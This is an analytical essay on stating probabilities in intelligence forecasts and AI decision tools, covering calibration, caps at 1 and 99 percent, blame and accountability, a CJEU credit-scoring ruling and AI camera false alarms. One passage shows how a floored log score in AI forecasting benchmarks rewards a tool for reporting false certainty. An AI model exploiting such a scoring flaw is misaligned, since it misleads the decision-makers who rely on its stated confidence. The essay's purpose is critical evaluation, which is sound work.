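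In another case, American confidence did hide a judgment about whether weapons were worth sending. Officials in Washington assumed that Russia would take Kyiv within weeks. In November 2021, Ukraine's new defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, visited the Pentagon and asked for more and better weapons. The Americans firmly refused, which he later compared to declining to buy expensive medicine for a neighbour with three days to live. The refusal made sense if Ukraine was certain to lose, because the weapons would have prevented little, but they might have been worth sending if defeat was only likely. This is Reznikov's interpretation, and the Americans may have had other reasons, such as fear of provoking Russia. But the forecast was wrong, and a prominent statement of doubt would have given officials a reason to reconsider.

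The warnings also risked making people less likely to believe later ones. Biden told reporters that he was "convinced" that Putin had decided to invade, according to *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI noted that critics were already comparing the repeated warnings to the boy who cried wolf. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* treats that story as a cost-loss problem and suggests that the boy's mistake may have been overestimating the villagers' rationality. If the work they lose by running up the hill is worth a tenth as much as the flock, the villagers should go whenever more than one warning in ten is true. Even if four in ten were true, the first three would all be false about 22 percent of the time. The villagers therefore stopped responding on far too little evidence, and they would have had less reason to stop if the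 boy had said "40 percent" each time.

Near-certainty can also make it harder for decision-makers to avoid responsibility. McChrystal, who by then advised the software company Rhombus Power, told The National (2023) that when data give clear indications of a coming conflict, decision-makers "can't dodge it" or pretend that it is unlikely. He has a point, although he was speaking for a company that sells such indications. A president who does nothing when the forecast is 30 percent can cite the 70 percent chance that there would be no conflict. The president loses that excuse at 97 percent and must either defend the decision on grounds of cost or explain why the forecast was not credible.

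### What officials do with numbers

Friedman and colleagues tested how officials respond to stated probabilities. Many people in intelligence worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour, so that leaders will take risks on weak evidence. In the experiments, 407 students, mostly military officers, at two American military colleges read fictional proposals. In one, for a hostage rescue, some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a suspected location, and others read that the chance was 65 percent. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported going ahead and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

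| Group | Support for acting: words | Support for acting: numbers | Support for waiting: words | Support for waiting: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 officials, hostage rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Numbers made this group more cautious on both questions, by about half a standard deviation. The other 208 officials read a wider set of proposals, including a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. On average, their support for acting fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. But it fell by 0.92 in the one version that matched the first group's. In a parallel survey of 1,458 members of the public, support fell by an average of 0.45.

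These results count against the idea that numbers create an illusion of rigour, since numbers did not consistently make people more willing to act in any scenario. They also give some support to the idea that stating doubt makes people think about it. Another possible explanation is that some readers took "likely" to mean more than 65 percent, and seeing the number lowered their estimate. Either way, the officials who saw numbers had a better idea of the odds when they chose.

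The experiments don't show what happens near certainty. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were there was never above 80 percent, so it did not compare 99 percent with 100. More caution is also not always better because, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right decision.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, the officials answered 35 questions about foreign policy, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or the seven official phrases. Those who used percentages expressed more unjustified certainty, especially if they were already poor forecasters. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure starts at 100 percent and comes down only to 90 or 95, while the phrase "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80 percent. Numbers therefore seem to help officials when they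 read estimates but make some of them more overconfident when they produce their own. Officials often do both, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that they are very overconfident, so a leader who receives a careful estimate of 70 percent may privately raise it to 95.

### Trust in software

The probabilities in those experiments came from fictional human analysts, and officials may treat a figure from software differently. Hughes and colleagues interviewed people across British intelligence and government in 2023 and early 2024, and ran a simulated scenario in which senior officials responded to AI-enriched intelligence. The officials wanted a lot of assurance about a system's performance and security before relying on it. They were more willing to trust AI to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They also trusted its findings more when a source that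 didn't use AI supported them.

These sensible habits suggest that senior officials were not simply deferring to machines. But taking part in a study about trust in AI may have made them more careful than they would be in a crisis. Their technical knowledge also varied widely, so some may not have known what assurance to ask for.

Hughes and colleagues recommend short expert briefings on a system's limitations before high-stakes decisions. They expect that officials may need less assurance as they become more comfortable with AI, and that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. That would be a good outcome if the comfort came from a record of accurate forecasts, but a bad one if it came only from habit, because an official can get used to a system without learning how often it is wrong.

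*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. It adds that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts who pass them on may spread an illusion of understanding. The article doesn't measure whether this has happened, but its argument suggests a weakness in any numerical cap. A tool could add "97 percent" to three pages of fluent, confident reasoning, and the reader may remember the reasoning better than the 3 percent chance that it is wrong.

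The CIA's planned AI "co-workers" will draft assessments and identify patterns, but human officers will still make the final judgment, according to *CIA moves to embed AI across intelligence workflows*. This safeguard is weaker if officers don't have time to check the sources behind each draft. An analyst who has to approve fifty drafts in an hour will mostly sign off on them without exercising judgment.

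### When police treat an alert as a fact

When police use AI tools, a probability can be lost before it reaches the person who acts on it. In October 2025, an AI-enhanced camera at a Baltimore high school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Officers arrived within moments, drew their weapons and handcuffed the 17-year-old. In another case, a Tennessee grandmother spent five months in jail after facial recognition software wrongly linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study technology and public administration, describe both cases in Salon and attribute them to people treating the probabilities that AI systems produce as certainties.

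These systems usually calculate a confidence score for each possible match, and engineers choose the score that triggers an alert. Setting it lower catches more real threats but causes more false alarms. As in the cost-loss rule, the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a gun compared with holding an innocent teenager at gunpoint. According to Lungu and Johnson, vendors or agencies often make this choice quietly. The officer who responds sees only the alert and may not know that anyone made a choice.

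An alert can also be much less likely to be correct than it seems. Suppose one in 10,000 objects a school's camera examines is a gun, and the camera recognises every gun but mistakes one in 1,000 harmless objects for one. Out of 10,000 objects, it will flag the one gun and about ten harmless objects. Only about one alert in eleven is real, even though the camera is right 99.9 percent of the time. A 9 percent chance of a gun at a school is a good reason to send someone to look, but officers who believe the chance is nearly 100 percent will arrive expecting to find one.

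Lungu and Johnson do not report what confidence level either system gave or whether the police saw it, so it is unclear whether displaying a probability would have prevented the mistakes. Keeping the woman in jail for five months also took many human decisions, and the officials who made them had time to check where she had been. The cases do show that a 99 percent cap is no protection if the software turns the probability into a yes or no before a person sees it.

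Courts handle uncertainty more openly. The law publicly sets thresholds according to the stakes, such as probable cause, the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some police departments have strict policies on when technology may supplement or replace an officer's discretion, but others have none.

### When a probability is a decision

Makers of such tools can reply that they only supply information and someone else decides. The German company SCHUFA made this argument to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which rejected it.

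SCHUFA scores people on the probability that they will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse sided with the company, and she took the commissioner to court.

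The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. As for the score's effect, the German court had found that banks refuse almost all loan applications from consumers whose scores are too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a bank draws strongly on it.

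The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask about the calculation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank generally doesn't have the details. Under the ruling, automated scoring of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

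The SCHUFA ruling weakens the claim that a tool only advises. SCHUFA's product was a probability, so the doubt was explicit, but this made no difference to the court, which looked at what the recipients did with the number. By that test, a tool that outputs "97 percent" is advisory if officials regularly question the figure and is making decisions if they almost never do.

The ruling makes the company that produces the probability answerable alongside the bank, even though the bank seems to be the one deciding. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score has applied the cost-loss rule, choosing the cut-off by weighing the profit on good loans against the losses on bad ones. It seems to have decided in advance for thousands of people. The bank remains responsible, but the company must answer for the part that only it can explain. That division is reasonable, since a bank can defend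 its cut-off but not a calculation it has never seen.

Lawyers soon applied the ruling more widely. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for other people's decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* also predicted effects well beyond banking. SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler scoring model and a free account where consumers can see their data and score. PwC Legal links these changes to concerns that grew after this and a later ruling.

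According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the judgment settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. But in March, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that a proposed EU reform would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

None of this binds an intelligence service directly. The GDPR does not cover national security, and a separate EU directive covers the police. Article 22 also protects individuals, so it would not apply to a forecast that one country will invade another. But an agency could borrow the court's test by recording how often analysts and officials depart from a tool's figure, and why. Few departures would be ambiguous, because people should agree with a tool that is usually right. A training exercise would be more informative. The agency could give officials a wrong figure of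 97 percent and reports that contradict it, then count how many notice the error.

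## Does a stated doubt protect the forecaster from blame?

Stating doubt also gives the forecaster an excuse if the forecast fails. If an analyst gives an invasion a 97 percent chance and it never comes, the analyst can say that this was one of the three cases in a hundred where it wouldn't. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that one outcome can prove a forecaster wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent, so no single event can refute a forecast made on a scale that excludes those figures. The maker of a synthesis tool can also say that the tool only supplied a probability and the customer chose to act on it.

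However, bad luck quickly stops being a believable excuse when forecasts near 100 percent keep failing. The table gives the chance that a forecaster's first few forecasts all fail, if the stated probabilities are right and the forecasts are independent.

| Stated probability | First one fails | First two fail | First three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
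| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

An analyst who says 60 percent can plausibly blame luck for three failures in a row. An honest forecaster who says 99 percent would fail twice in a row only once in 10,000 tries. Stopping at 99 percent instead of 100 therefore gives very little protection from blame, and someone who mainly wanted that protection would stay near the middle of the scale.

A stated doubt protects the forecaster more when nobody counts the errors. A tool that makes 3,000 claims at 99 percent certainty should get about 30 wrong. If it gets 300 wrong and nobody counts them, its maker can still excuse each error as the 1 percent case.

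### Vague wording

Vague wording protects a forecaster in a different way. A long enough record can show that someone's 97 percent forecasts are wrong too often, but nobody can score a forecast that fits every outcome. Tetlock and Mellers give an invented but typical example, which says that North Korea's regime will "quite likely" keep making threats, but that its change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts towards either confrontation or conciliation. Its writer could claim foresight if nothing changed, if North Korea attacked Seoul, or if it began Chinese-style economic reforms.

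Tetlock and Mellers suspect that agencies use vague phrases such as "quite possible" partly to protect themselves. If politicians blame an agency for events that nobody could have predicted, it is sensible for the agency to be as informative as it honestly can while leaving critics as little as possible to test. Officials give other reasons, including that numbers would imply too much rigour. Tetlock and Mellers reply that analysts who mean anything from 10 to 70 percent by "quite possible" can say so. That is a good answer to the officials' objection, but it does not establish that agencies are protecting themselves, which Tetlock and Mellers infer from the incentives.

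After speaking with hundreds of practitioners, Friedman (*War and Chance*, 2019) thinks that deliberate evasion is uncommon and occurs mostly among pundits and at the highest levels of government. People may not admit to evasion in conversation. But some hedging has other causes, since the analysts whom Kelly and Mandel tested were too cautious on true-or-false questions even when they had little reason to fear blame.

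### Do clear numbers attract unfair blame?

Many analysts worry that they will be blamed even when they state their doubt. If they put the chance of a coup at 10 percent and the coup happens, readers may decide they were wrong. Tetlock and Mellers describe two well-known biases that make this likely. People who know how things turned out exaggerate how predictable the outcome was, and they judge a decision more by its result than by the reasoning behind it. Friedman adds that the worry is not purely selfish, because analysts who lose their readers' trust, even undeservedly, become less useful.

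His main example suggests that vague words can be worse. In February 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy's administration that a CIA plan to land an invasion force in Cuba had "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the officer who wrote their report, later said the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled understanding that the plan would probably fail. The head of the Marine Corps thought it should have worked, and the plan's supporters quoted the report's phrase in its favour. After the Bay of Pigs landing failed, Kennedy complained that the chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". Fifteen years later, Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

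If the report had said 30 percent, the chiefs would have had a written defence. Drawing on experiments and a review of perceived intelligence failures, Friedman suggests that the usual view may be backwards, because vague estimates let critics make a judgment look worse than it was. Heard (2019), a CIA officer who reviewed the book under a pen name, summarises the historical finding more modestly, saying that failure to engage seriously with uncertainty draws blame as often as specific figures do. Heard also warns that policymakers remember their own history in ways that flatter them. Kennedy had an obvious reason to recall that nobody had warned him, and he might have found fault with a written 30 percent too.

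Experiments avoid the problem of self-serving memories. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert described the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", as "20% likelihood", or as both, in one order or the other. The participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated the expert again. The ratings fell in every group, least for the number alone and most for the word alone. They also fell more for "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" than for the number alone. In two further experiments, ratings again fell least when the expert used only numbers, whether a single figure or a range.

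The likely reason is that people hear "unlikely" as "it won't happen". In earlier research that Jenkins and colleagues review, people saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence about which outcome was unlikely. They tended to pick a value beyond those on the chart. Putting a number before the word almost removed this effect, so an agency that gives both might do better to put the number first.

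One experiment suggests that stating doubt gives a forecaster some protection from blame. Dieckmann and colleagues (2010) found that when a forecast about a terrorist attack turned out wrong, people blamed the forecaster less for having given a range than for having given a single percentage. However, Jenkins and colleagues did not find that ranges did better than single figures.

These findings don't transfer easily to forecasts near certainty. The volcano forecast was for 20 percent, and the people judging it were members of the public with nothing at stake. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, note that the advantage of numbers does not appear consistently for high probabilities. They suggest that credibility depends on whether the wording pointed towards what happened. "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "20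 percent" is more neutral. "Almost certain" and "97 percent" both point firmly towards the event, so an analyst who used either would probably look equally wrong if it didn't happen. The analyst could correctly say that 97 percent left a 3 percent chance of this, but that may not persuade many people.

### Accountability ping-pong

Blame for single outcomes can also change what agencies report. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle they call accountability ping-pong. Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it starts issuing warnings on weaker evidence. More of its warnings then prove false, and critics accuse it of raising false alarms. The agency responds by demanding stronger evidence, and eventually it misses another threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics said that American agencies had failed to piece together the evidence they had. After the invasion of Iraq,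 critics said that the agencies had drawn connections the evidence did not support. This sequence fits the cycle, but it does not prove that the first round of criticism caused the second mistake.

An example makes the problem clearer. Suppose an agency watches 200 authoritarian governments, of which 100 are unstable and will fall. The signs of instability overlap, so some stable governments look shaky and some shaky ones look stable. If the evidence for each group follows a bell curve and the two centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart, the agency can choose among results like these:

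| Evidence needed for a warning | Falls it warns of | Falls it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 50 | 7 |
| Moderate | 77 | 23 | 23 |
| Weak | 93 | 7 | 50 |

Ping-pong moves the agency up and down this table without making it better at telling the two kinds of government apart. If better methods moved the centres 2 standard deviations apart, the agency could warn of 84 falls with only 16 false alarms. People who hate missed threats and people who hate false alarms would both prefer that to the moderate row. Tetlock and Mellers stress that nobody knows how much real agencies could improve, and that nobody will find out while the blame game remains the main way of judging them.

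Stating a probability can partly protect an agency from blame. If it reports a 30 percent chance of an attack, it can leave officials to decide whether that risk deserves a response. The agency could still react to blame for a missed attack by inflating its later figures, perhaps reporting 60 percent when it would otherwise have reported 30. But then events it rated at 60 percent would happen only about 30 percent of the time, which a comparison of its forecasts with outcomes would reveal.

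Someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed attack. If the agency does not decide this quietly, elected officials must do so openly, which they may not welcome. Tetlock and Mellers doubt that many politicians would admit to tolerating any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance means accepting an unlimited number of false alarms.

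### Answering for the method or for the result

Forecasters can be held accountable for how accurate they were (outcome accountability) or for how they reached their judgments (process accountability). Under process accountability they may have to show, for example, that they weighed alternatives and described their sources properly, as ODNI's standards require. According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), working analysts often answer more for following procedures than for accuracy, on the assumption that good procedure leads to accuracy.

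Analysts can evade both process and outcome accountability. Under process accountability, an analyst whose forecasts keep failing can point to a completed checklist. Under outcome accountability, a careless analyst gets credit for a lucky guess, at least if the judges look at only a few cases.

Accountability of either kind does not reliably improve judgment. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call it "no panacea" after surveying a large body of experiments. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more self-critically under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, they have to learn that they will need to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know, and the audience has to care more about accuracy and how they reached their answer than about getting a particular answer. People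 who know what the audience wants to hear tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for justifications. An analyst facing a congressional committee after a failure is in almost the worst situation for thinking clearly, having already taken a position and knowing what each party wants to hear.

For years, such experiments seemed to favour process accountability, but most were short. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, ran a longer test. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Those who had to answer for something did better than the rest. Answering for results improved accuracy more than answering for process, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters who answered for their process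 were better at sharing useful knowledge, and those who answered for both gained some of each benefit.

These forecasters were judged on their accuracy across many questions, which is very different from facing a hearing about one disaster. The study therefore supports outcome accountability only where someone scores the forecasts. The forecasters were also volunteers, so their careers were not at stake.

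Agencies assume that analysts who follow the standards make more accurate forecasts, and they could test this. Managers already rate how well analysts follow the standards, so an agency would only need to score the analysts' forecasts and compare the scores with the ratings. Tetlock and Mellers warn that highly rated analysts might not be more accurate, because managers may give better ratings to analysts who agree with them.

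### Answering for a record

Forecasters should answer for their scored record rather than for single forecasts, because bad luck can excuse one miss but not a long run of them. This is the best reply to the charge that a stated doubt lets them evade blame.

A track record also penalizes defensive hedging. Suppose an analyst believes that an event is 97 percent likely but reports 80 percent to be safe. The expected Brier score doubles, from 0.029 to 0.058. Over several hundred forecasts, that would make the analyst look clearly worse than an equally knowledgeable colleague who reported 97. The penalty discourages hedging only if the agency cares more about the average than about the worst headline. If one notorious miss can end a career, the analyst still has a reason to hedge.

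In July 2026, practitioners who build intelligence programs proposed such a record in The Cipher Brief. An analyst using AI tools would store each judgment as structured data when making it, as well as delivering a finished report. The data would include how reliable a source is, how credible its information is and how much weight it should carry. The system would keep every judgment unchanged and score it once the outcome was known, so an analyst could not soften a forecast in hindsight. When a forecast failed, a reviewer could look for the weighting that had caused the mistake.

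They say that this would not by itself make analysts more accurate, but that it would make accuracy measurable for the first time in history. The second claim is overstated, because the Canadian unit began recording numerical forecasts in 2005, but that unit recorded only a probability for each forecast. If the reasoning were stored as well, a reviewer could examine the method and the result together, which would combine the two kinds of accountability.

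The plan to trace failures needs care because a 97 percent forecast can fail even when every weighting behind it was right, and a reviewer looking for something to blame will usually find it. Correcting weights after each failure would repeat accountability ping-pong inside the software. A reviewer should change a source's weight only after many judgments that relied on it have turned out badly.

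The stored judgment may also differ from what the customer saw. Under the proposal, customers could question a chatbot at any time about the analysts' latest views. If the record gives a 72 percent chance of an attack and the chatbot tells an official that an attack is coming, the analyst would get a good score even though the official's warning left out the doubt. The system would have to store the chatbot's answers too, and someone would have to score them.

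### What the maker of a tool should answer for

The official who acts on a probability is responsible for that choice, but whoever produced the probability should answer for its quality, because no customer can judge that from one forecast. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which had to answer for a credit score that only it could explain.

If a tool's 99 percent claims prove false 5 percent of the time, its maker cannot fairly reply that it warned of some doubt, because it understated the doubt by a factor of five. A contract could hold the maker to its stated error rate, for example by declaring a breach if 8 or more of 300 independent claims at 99 percent prove false. A tool that was right 99 percent of the time would fail that test only about 1 percent of the time, while one that was right 95 percent of the time would fail it about 98 percent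 of the time.

The maker could still try to avoid blame by replacing the model. Each new version starts without a record, so the maker can attribute past misses to software it no longer sells. Testing the new version on old questions does not solve this, because it may have learned the answers in training. Customers could judge the maker on all its versions together, and treat a new version's 99 percent claims with caution until it has its own record.

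### Who keeps the score?

Neither the analysts nor the tool's maker should decide which of their forecasts came true. In Canada, Alan Barnes at first tracked the outcomes of his own unit's forecasts, and a less scrupulous manager could have scored the close calls in the unit's favor. A permanent system would need an office to judge outcomes that did not write the forecasts and does not benefit from good scores.

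Different readers need different parts of the record. Analysts need their own results soon after the event, but Kelly and Mandel report that analysts seldom get them. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players do get quick feedback, and are very well calibrated. Tetlock and Mellers want the White House and Congress to see how agencies measure their accuracy and how the agencies compare with rivals such as prediction markets. Overseers should probably see groups of forecasts first, because even an excellent tool that makes 1,000 claims at 99 percent will get about ten wrong, and a hostile politician could read out all ten at a hearing. The public could see little more than totals, since a single forecast might reveal a secret source.

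Intelligence organisations rarely track their forecasts in this way. Mandel, writing in Policy Options, attributes this partly to the time it takes. Software can now do much of the recording, but people still have to settle disputed outcomes.

Tetlock and Mellers also list the risks for the first agency to publish scores. Critics might punish it for revealing its mistakes instead of crediting its honesty. Its analysts might do no better than a prediction market. If it invited its critics to compete, they might often win, and policymakers might then start to ignore the agency. An agency with a mediocre published record could look worse than one with no record, so its leaders have little reason to go first unless the people they answer to demand scores from every agency.

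## What is lost by barring 0 and 100 percent, and what could be done instead?

The loss depends on which of three limits a tool uses, and people often confuse them. A tool can exclude exactly 0 and 100 percent but allow any probability between them. It can stop at 1 and 99 percent. Or it can round every probability to one of a few broad bands. The American scale combines the last two, since analysts choose from seven bands and the outer ones end at 1 and 99 percent. The table applies each limit to two probabilities that the evidence fully justifies.

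| Limit | 99.9% becomes | 1 in 10,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Never exactly 0 or 100% | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Never beyond 1 or 99% | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| Rounding to the middle of seven equal bands | about 93% | about 1 in 14 |

### Staying just short of certainty

Almost nothing is lost by barring forecasts of exactly 0 and 100 percent. The software used in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) moves forecasts below 0.0001 percent or above 99.9999 percent to those limits before calculating a log score, and Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) use the same limits in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*. The limits take one millionth of a point from a forecaster who was rightly certain and reduce the penalty for one who was wrongly certain from infinity to 13.8. They could mislead a decision-maker only where the possible loss is about a million times the cost of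 preventing it.

Developers have to put the limit in the right place. *AlphaBet* (2026), which covers training language models to forecast events, examines a log score that treats any probability below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent when that outcome happens. A tool that reports 100 percent then gets a perfect score when it is right and a penalty of only 6.9 when it is wrong. If the tool's actual estimate is 99.95 percent, its expected penalty is 0.0040 for reporting that estimate and 0.0035 for reporting 100 percent, so the score rewards false certainty. On a yes-or-no question, the same problem arises for any estimate above about 99.7 percent.

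*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of tests for AI forecasters, uses the same floor in its log score. The remedy is to limit the forecast itself at both ends before scoring it, so that a forecast of 100 percent scores no better than one of 99.9 percent. The Brier score needs no floor and doesn't have this problem.

### Stopping at 1 and 99 percent

The American limits also look harmless when judged by average scores. If an event has a 99.9 percent chance of happening and the analyst reports 99, the expected Brier score rises by 0.00008 and the expected log score by 0.007. Nobody would notice either change in the average of a few hundred forecasts.

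Average scores barely reflect skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and gets an average Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.1. The second forecaster looks clearly better, but an agency worried about surprise attacks would probably prefer the first.

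A cap can even improve the log score for a bad reason. Paleka and colleagues work out what happens when coders record a fixed share of outcomes wrongly, assuming that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If that share is η, the forecaster gets the best expected score by going no lower than this floor, and no closer than that to 100 percent:

best floor = 2η / (1 + 2η)

If coders record the wrong outcome 0.5 percent of the time, the best limits are almost exactly 1 and 99 percent. If they are wrong 2 percent of the time, the best limits are about 4 and 96 percent. This could easily matter in practice, because an AI search tool used to settle forecasting questions got 1 to 5 percent of them wrong. But the cap improves scores only because some outcomes are recorded wrongly, and the decision-maker still receives a less accurate probability. An agency whose scores improve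 under a cap should check its coding for errors before concluding that the cap made its forecasts better.

The real damage appears when someone combines the capped figures. Suppose a tool follows a missile launcher by making twenty matches between satellite images. It is 99.99 percent sure of each match, and the possible errors are independent. The chance that it followed the same launcher throughout is:

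0.9999²⁰ ≈ 99.8 percent

If the software caps each match at 99 percent before multiplying, the answer is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent

The decision-maker sees an 18 percent chance of a mistake instead of 0.2 percent. That is about ninety times too high, even though the cap changed each match's probability by less than one percentage point. A developer can avoid this by capping only the final answer. That doesn't help when several agencies' tools use one another's results, because each tool still caps its answer before the next one uses it.

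A floor causes the same trouble when someone adds up probabilities. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 sites for the risk of an attack this year, and each has a true risk of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of attacks is 0.1, or about one every ten years. With a 1 percent floor, the tool predicts ten attacks a year.

Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution against a 1-in-10,000 threat is worthwhile only if the loss it would prevent exceeds 10,000 times its cost. A 1 percent floor lowers that threshold to 100 times. If guarding a site costs £10,000 and would prevent a loss of £5 million, an official who trusted the floor would guard all 1,000 sites, spending £10 million to prevent expected losses totalling £500,000.

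The official also can't tell which sites need guards most, because all 1,000 look the same on a scale that starts at 1 percent. If ten of the sites really had a risk of 1 in 200, guarding only those would prevent about a third of the expected attacks.

In some cases, a floor rules out any useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A knowledgeable forecaster might give five front-runners 10 percent each and everyone else about 0.5 percent. With a 1 percent floor, the probabilities add up to 100 percent only if every cardinal gets exactly 1 percent, a forecast that requires no knowledge of the candidates.

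The effect of a floor also depends on the period the question covers. A 1 percent chance every day comes to a 97 percent chance over a year, so a tool with a 1 percent floor that reported daily on the risk of an accidental missile launch would imply that one was almost inevitable. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, will not discuss the probability of nuclear war without specifying a period, and says the annual figure would have to be very small to be acceptable. The chance of a war within a century is 63 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent, but 1 percent if the annual risk is 1 in 10,000. An official comparing two policies with those annual risks would see the same figure for both on the American scale, which would hide the most important difference between them.

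### Rounding to broad bands

The best evidence on bands comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournament forecasts. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 of the project's volunteers made on 380 questions, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They moved each forecast to the middle of its band and measured how much worse the Brier score became. They averaged the results by question to avoid counting related forecasts as separate evidence. They also analyzed "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of performers in each year, separately.

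| Forecasters | American bands (2015) | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% worse | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The American bands do little harm to most people's forecasts. They harm the superforecasters' forecasts more, but far less than seven equal bands do, probably because the American bands are narrow at the ends. A few questions also account for much of the superforecasters' average loss. Their median loss was 1.7 percent with the American bands and 10.2 percent with equal ones.

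Near the ends of the scale, rounding helped some forecasters and hurt others. Rounding to seven equal bands made the superforecasters' forecasts above 86 percent worse by an average of 85.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for their forecasts near an even chance. For the volunteers as a whole, rounding forecasts above 86 percent slightly worsened the average score but improved the score on the typical question by 0.5 percent, or by 7.5 percent under the log score.

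Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0 and 100 to 1 and 99 before calculating that last figure, because 19 percent of the forecasts claimed complete certainty. The ordinary volunteers' forecasts were therefore already within the American cap, yet they still scored better when rounding lowered their highest forecasts to about 93 percent. A single limit for everyone will be either too loose for these volunteers or too tight for the best forecasters.

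The study does not separately measure what is lost by stopping at 99 percent, because its top American band covered 95 to 100 percent. It also assumes that readers take each band to mean its midpoint. Readers' interpretations vary much more, so bands expressed in words probably lose more than the table shows.

Analysts sometimes use even fewer bands than the official scale offers. A January 2017 report by American agencies on Russian interference in the presidential election included a scale of likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". If readers take confidence levels as probabilities, they are working with a three-band scale, and using three bands made the volunteers' forecasts 11.8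 percent worse.

According to *Review War and Chance*, Friedman wants analysts to replace the bands with a single figure, such as 75 percent instead of 70 to 85. The volunteers seem to have found this natural, since about a quarter of their forecasts were not multiples of five. Whole percentages are precise enough for the middle of the scale, but they again leave no figure between 99 and 100, so the ends need something else.

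### Plain facts and long odds

One option is to keep established facts off the scale, as Kent did with the airfield's location. A synthesis tool could state a runway's length or the date of a speech without odds, and link to the source so readers can check it.

Barring 0 and 100 percent forces an analyst who is 99.9 percent sure to choose between a judgment of "almost certain", which on the American scale means at least a 1 percent chance of error, and a flat statement of fact, which implies none. Some statements of fact also turn out to be false, and nobody scores them because they carry no probability. An agency could count the ones it later withdraws. If it withdrew 2 in every 10,000, readers would know that its statements of fact were about 99.98 percent reliable, assuming it caught most of its mistakes.

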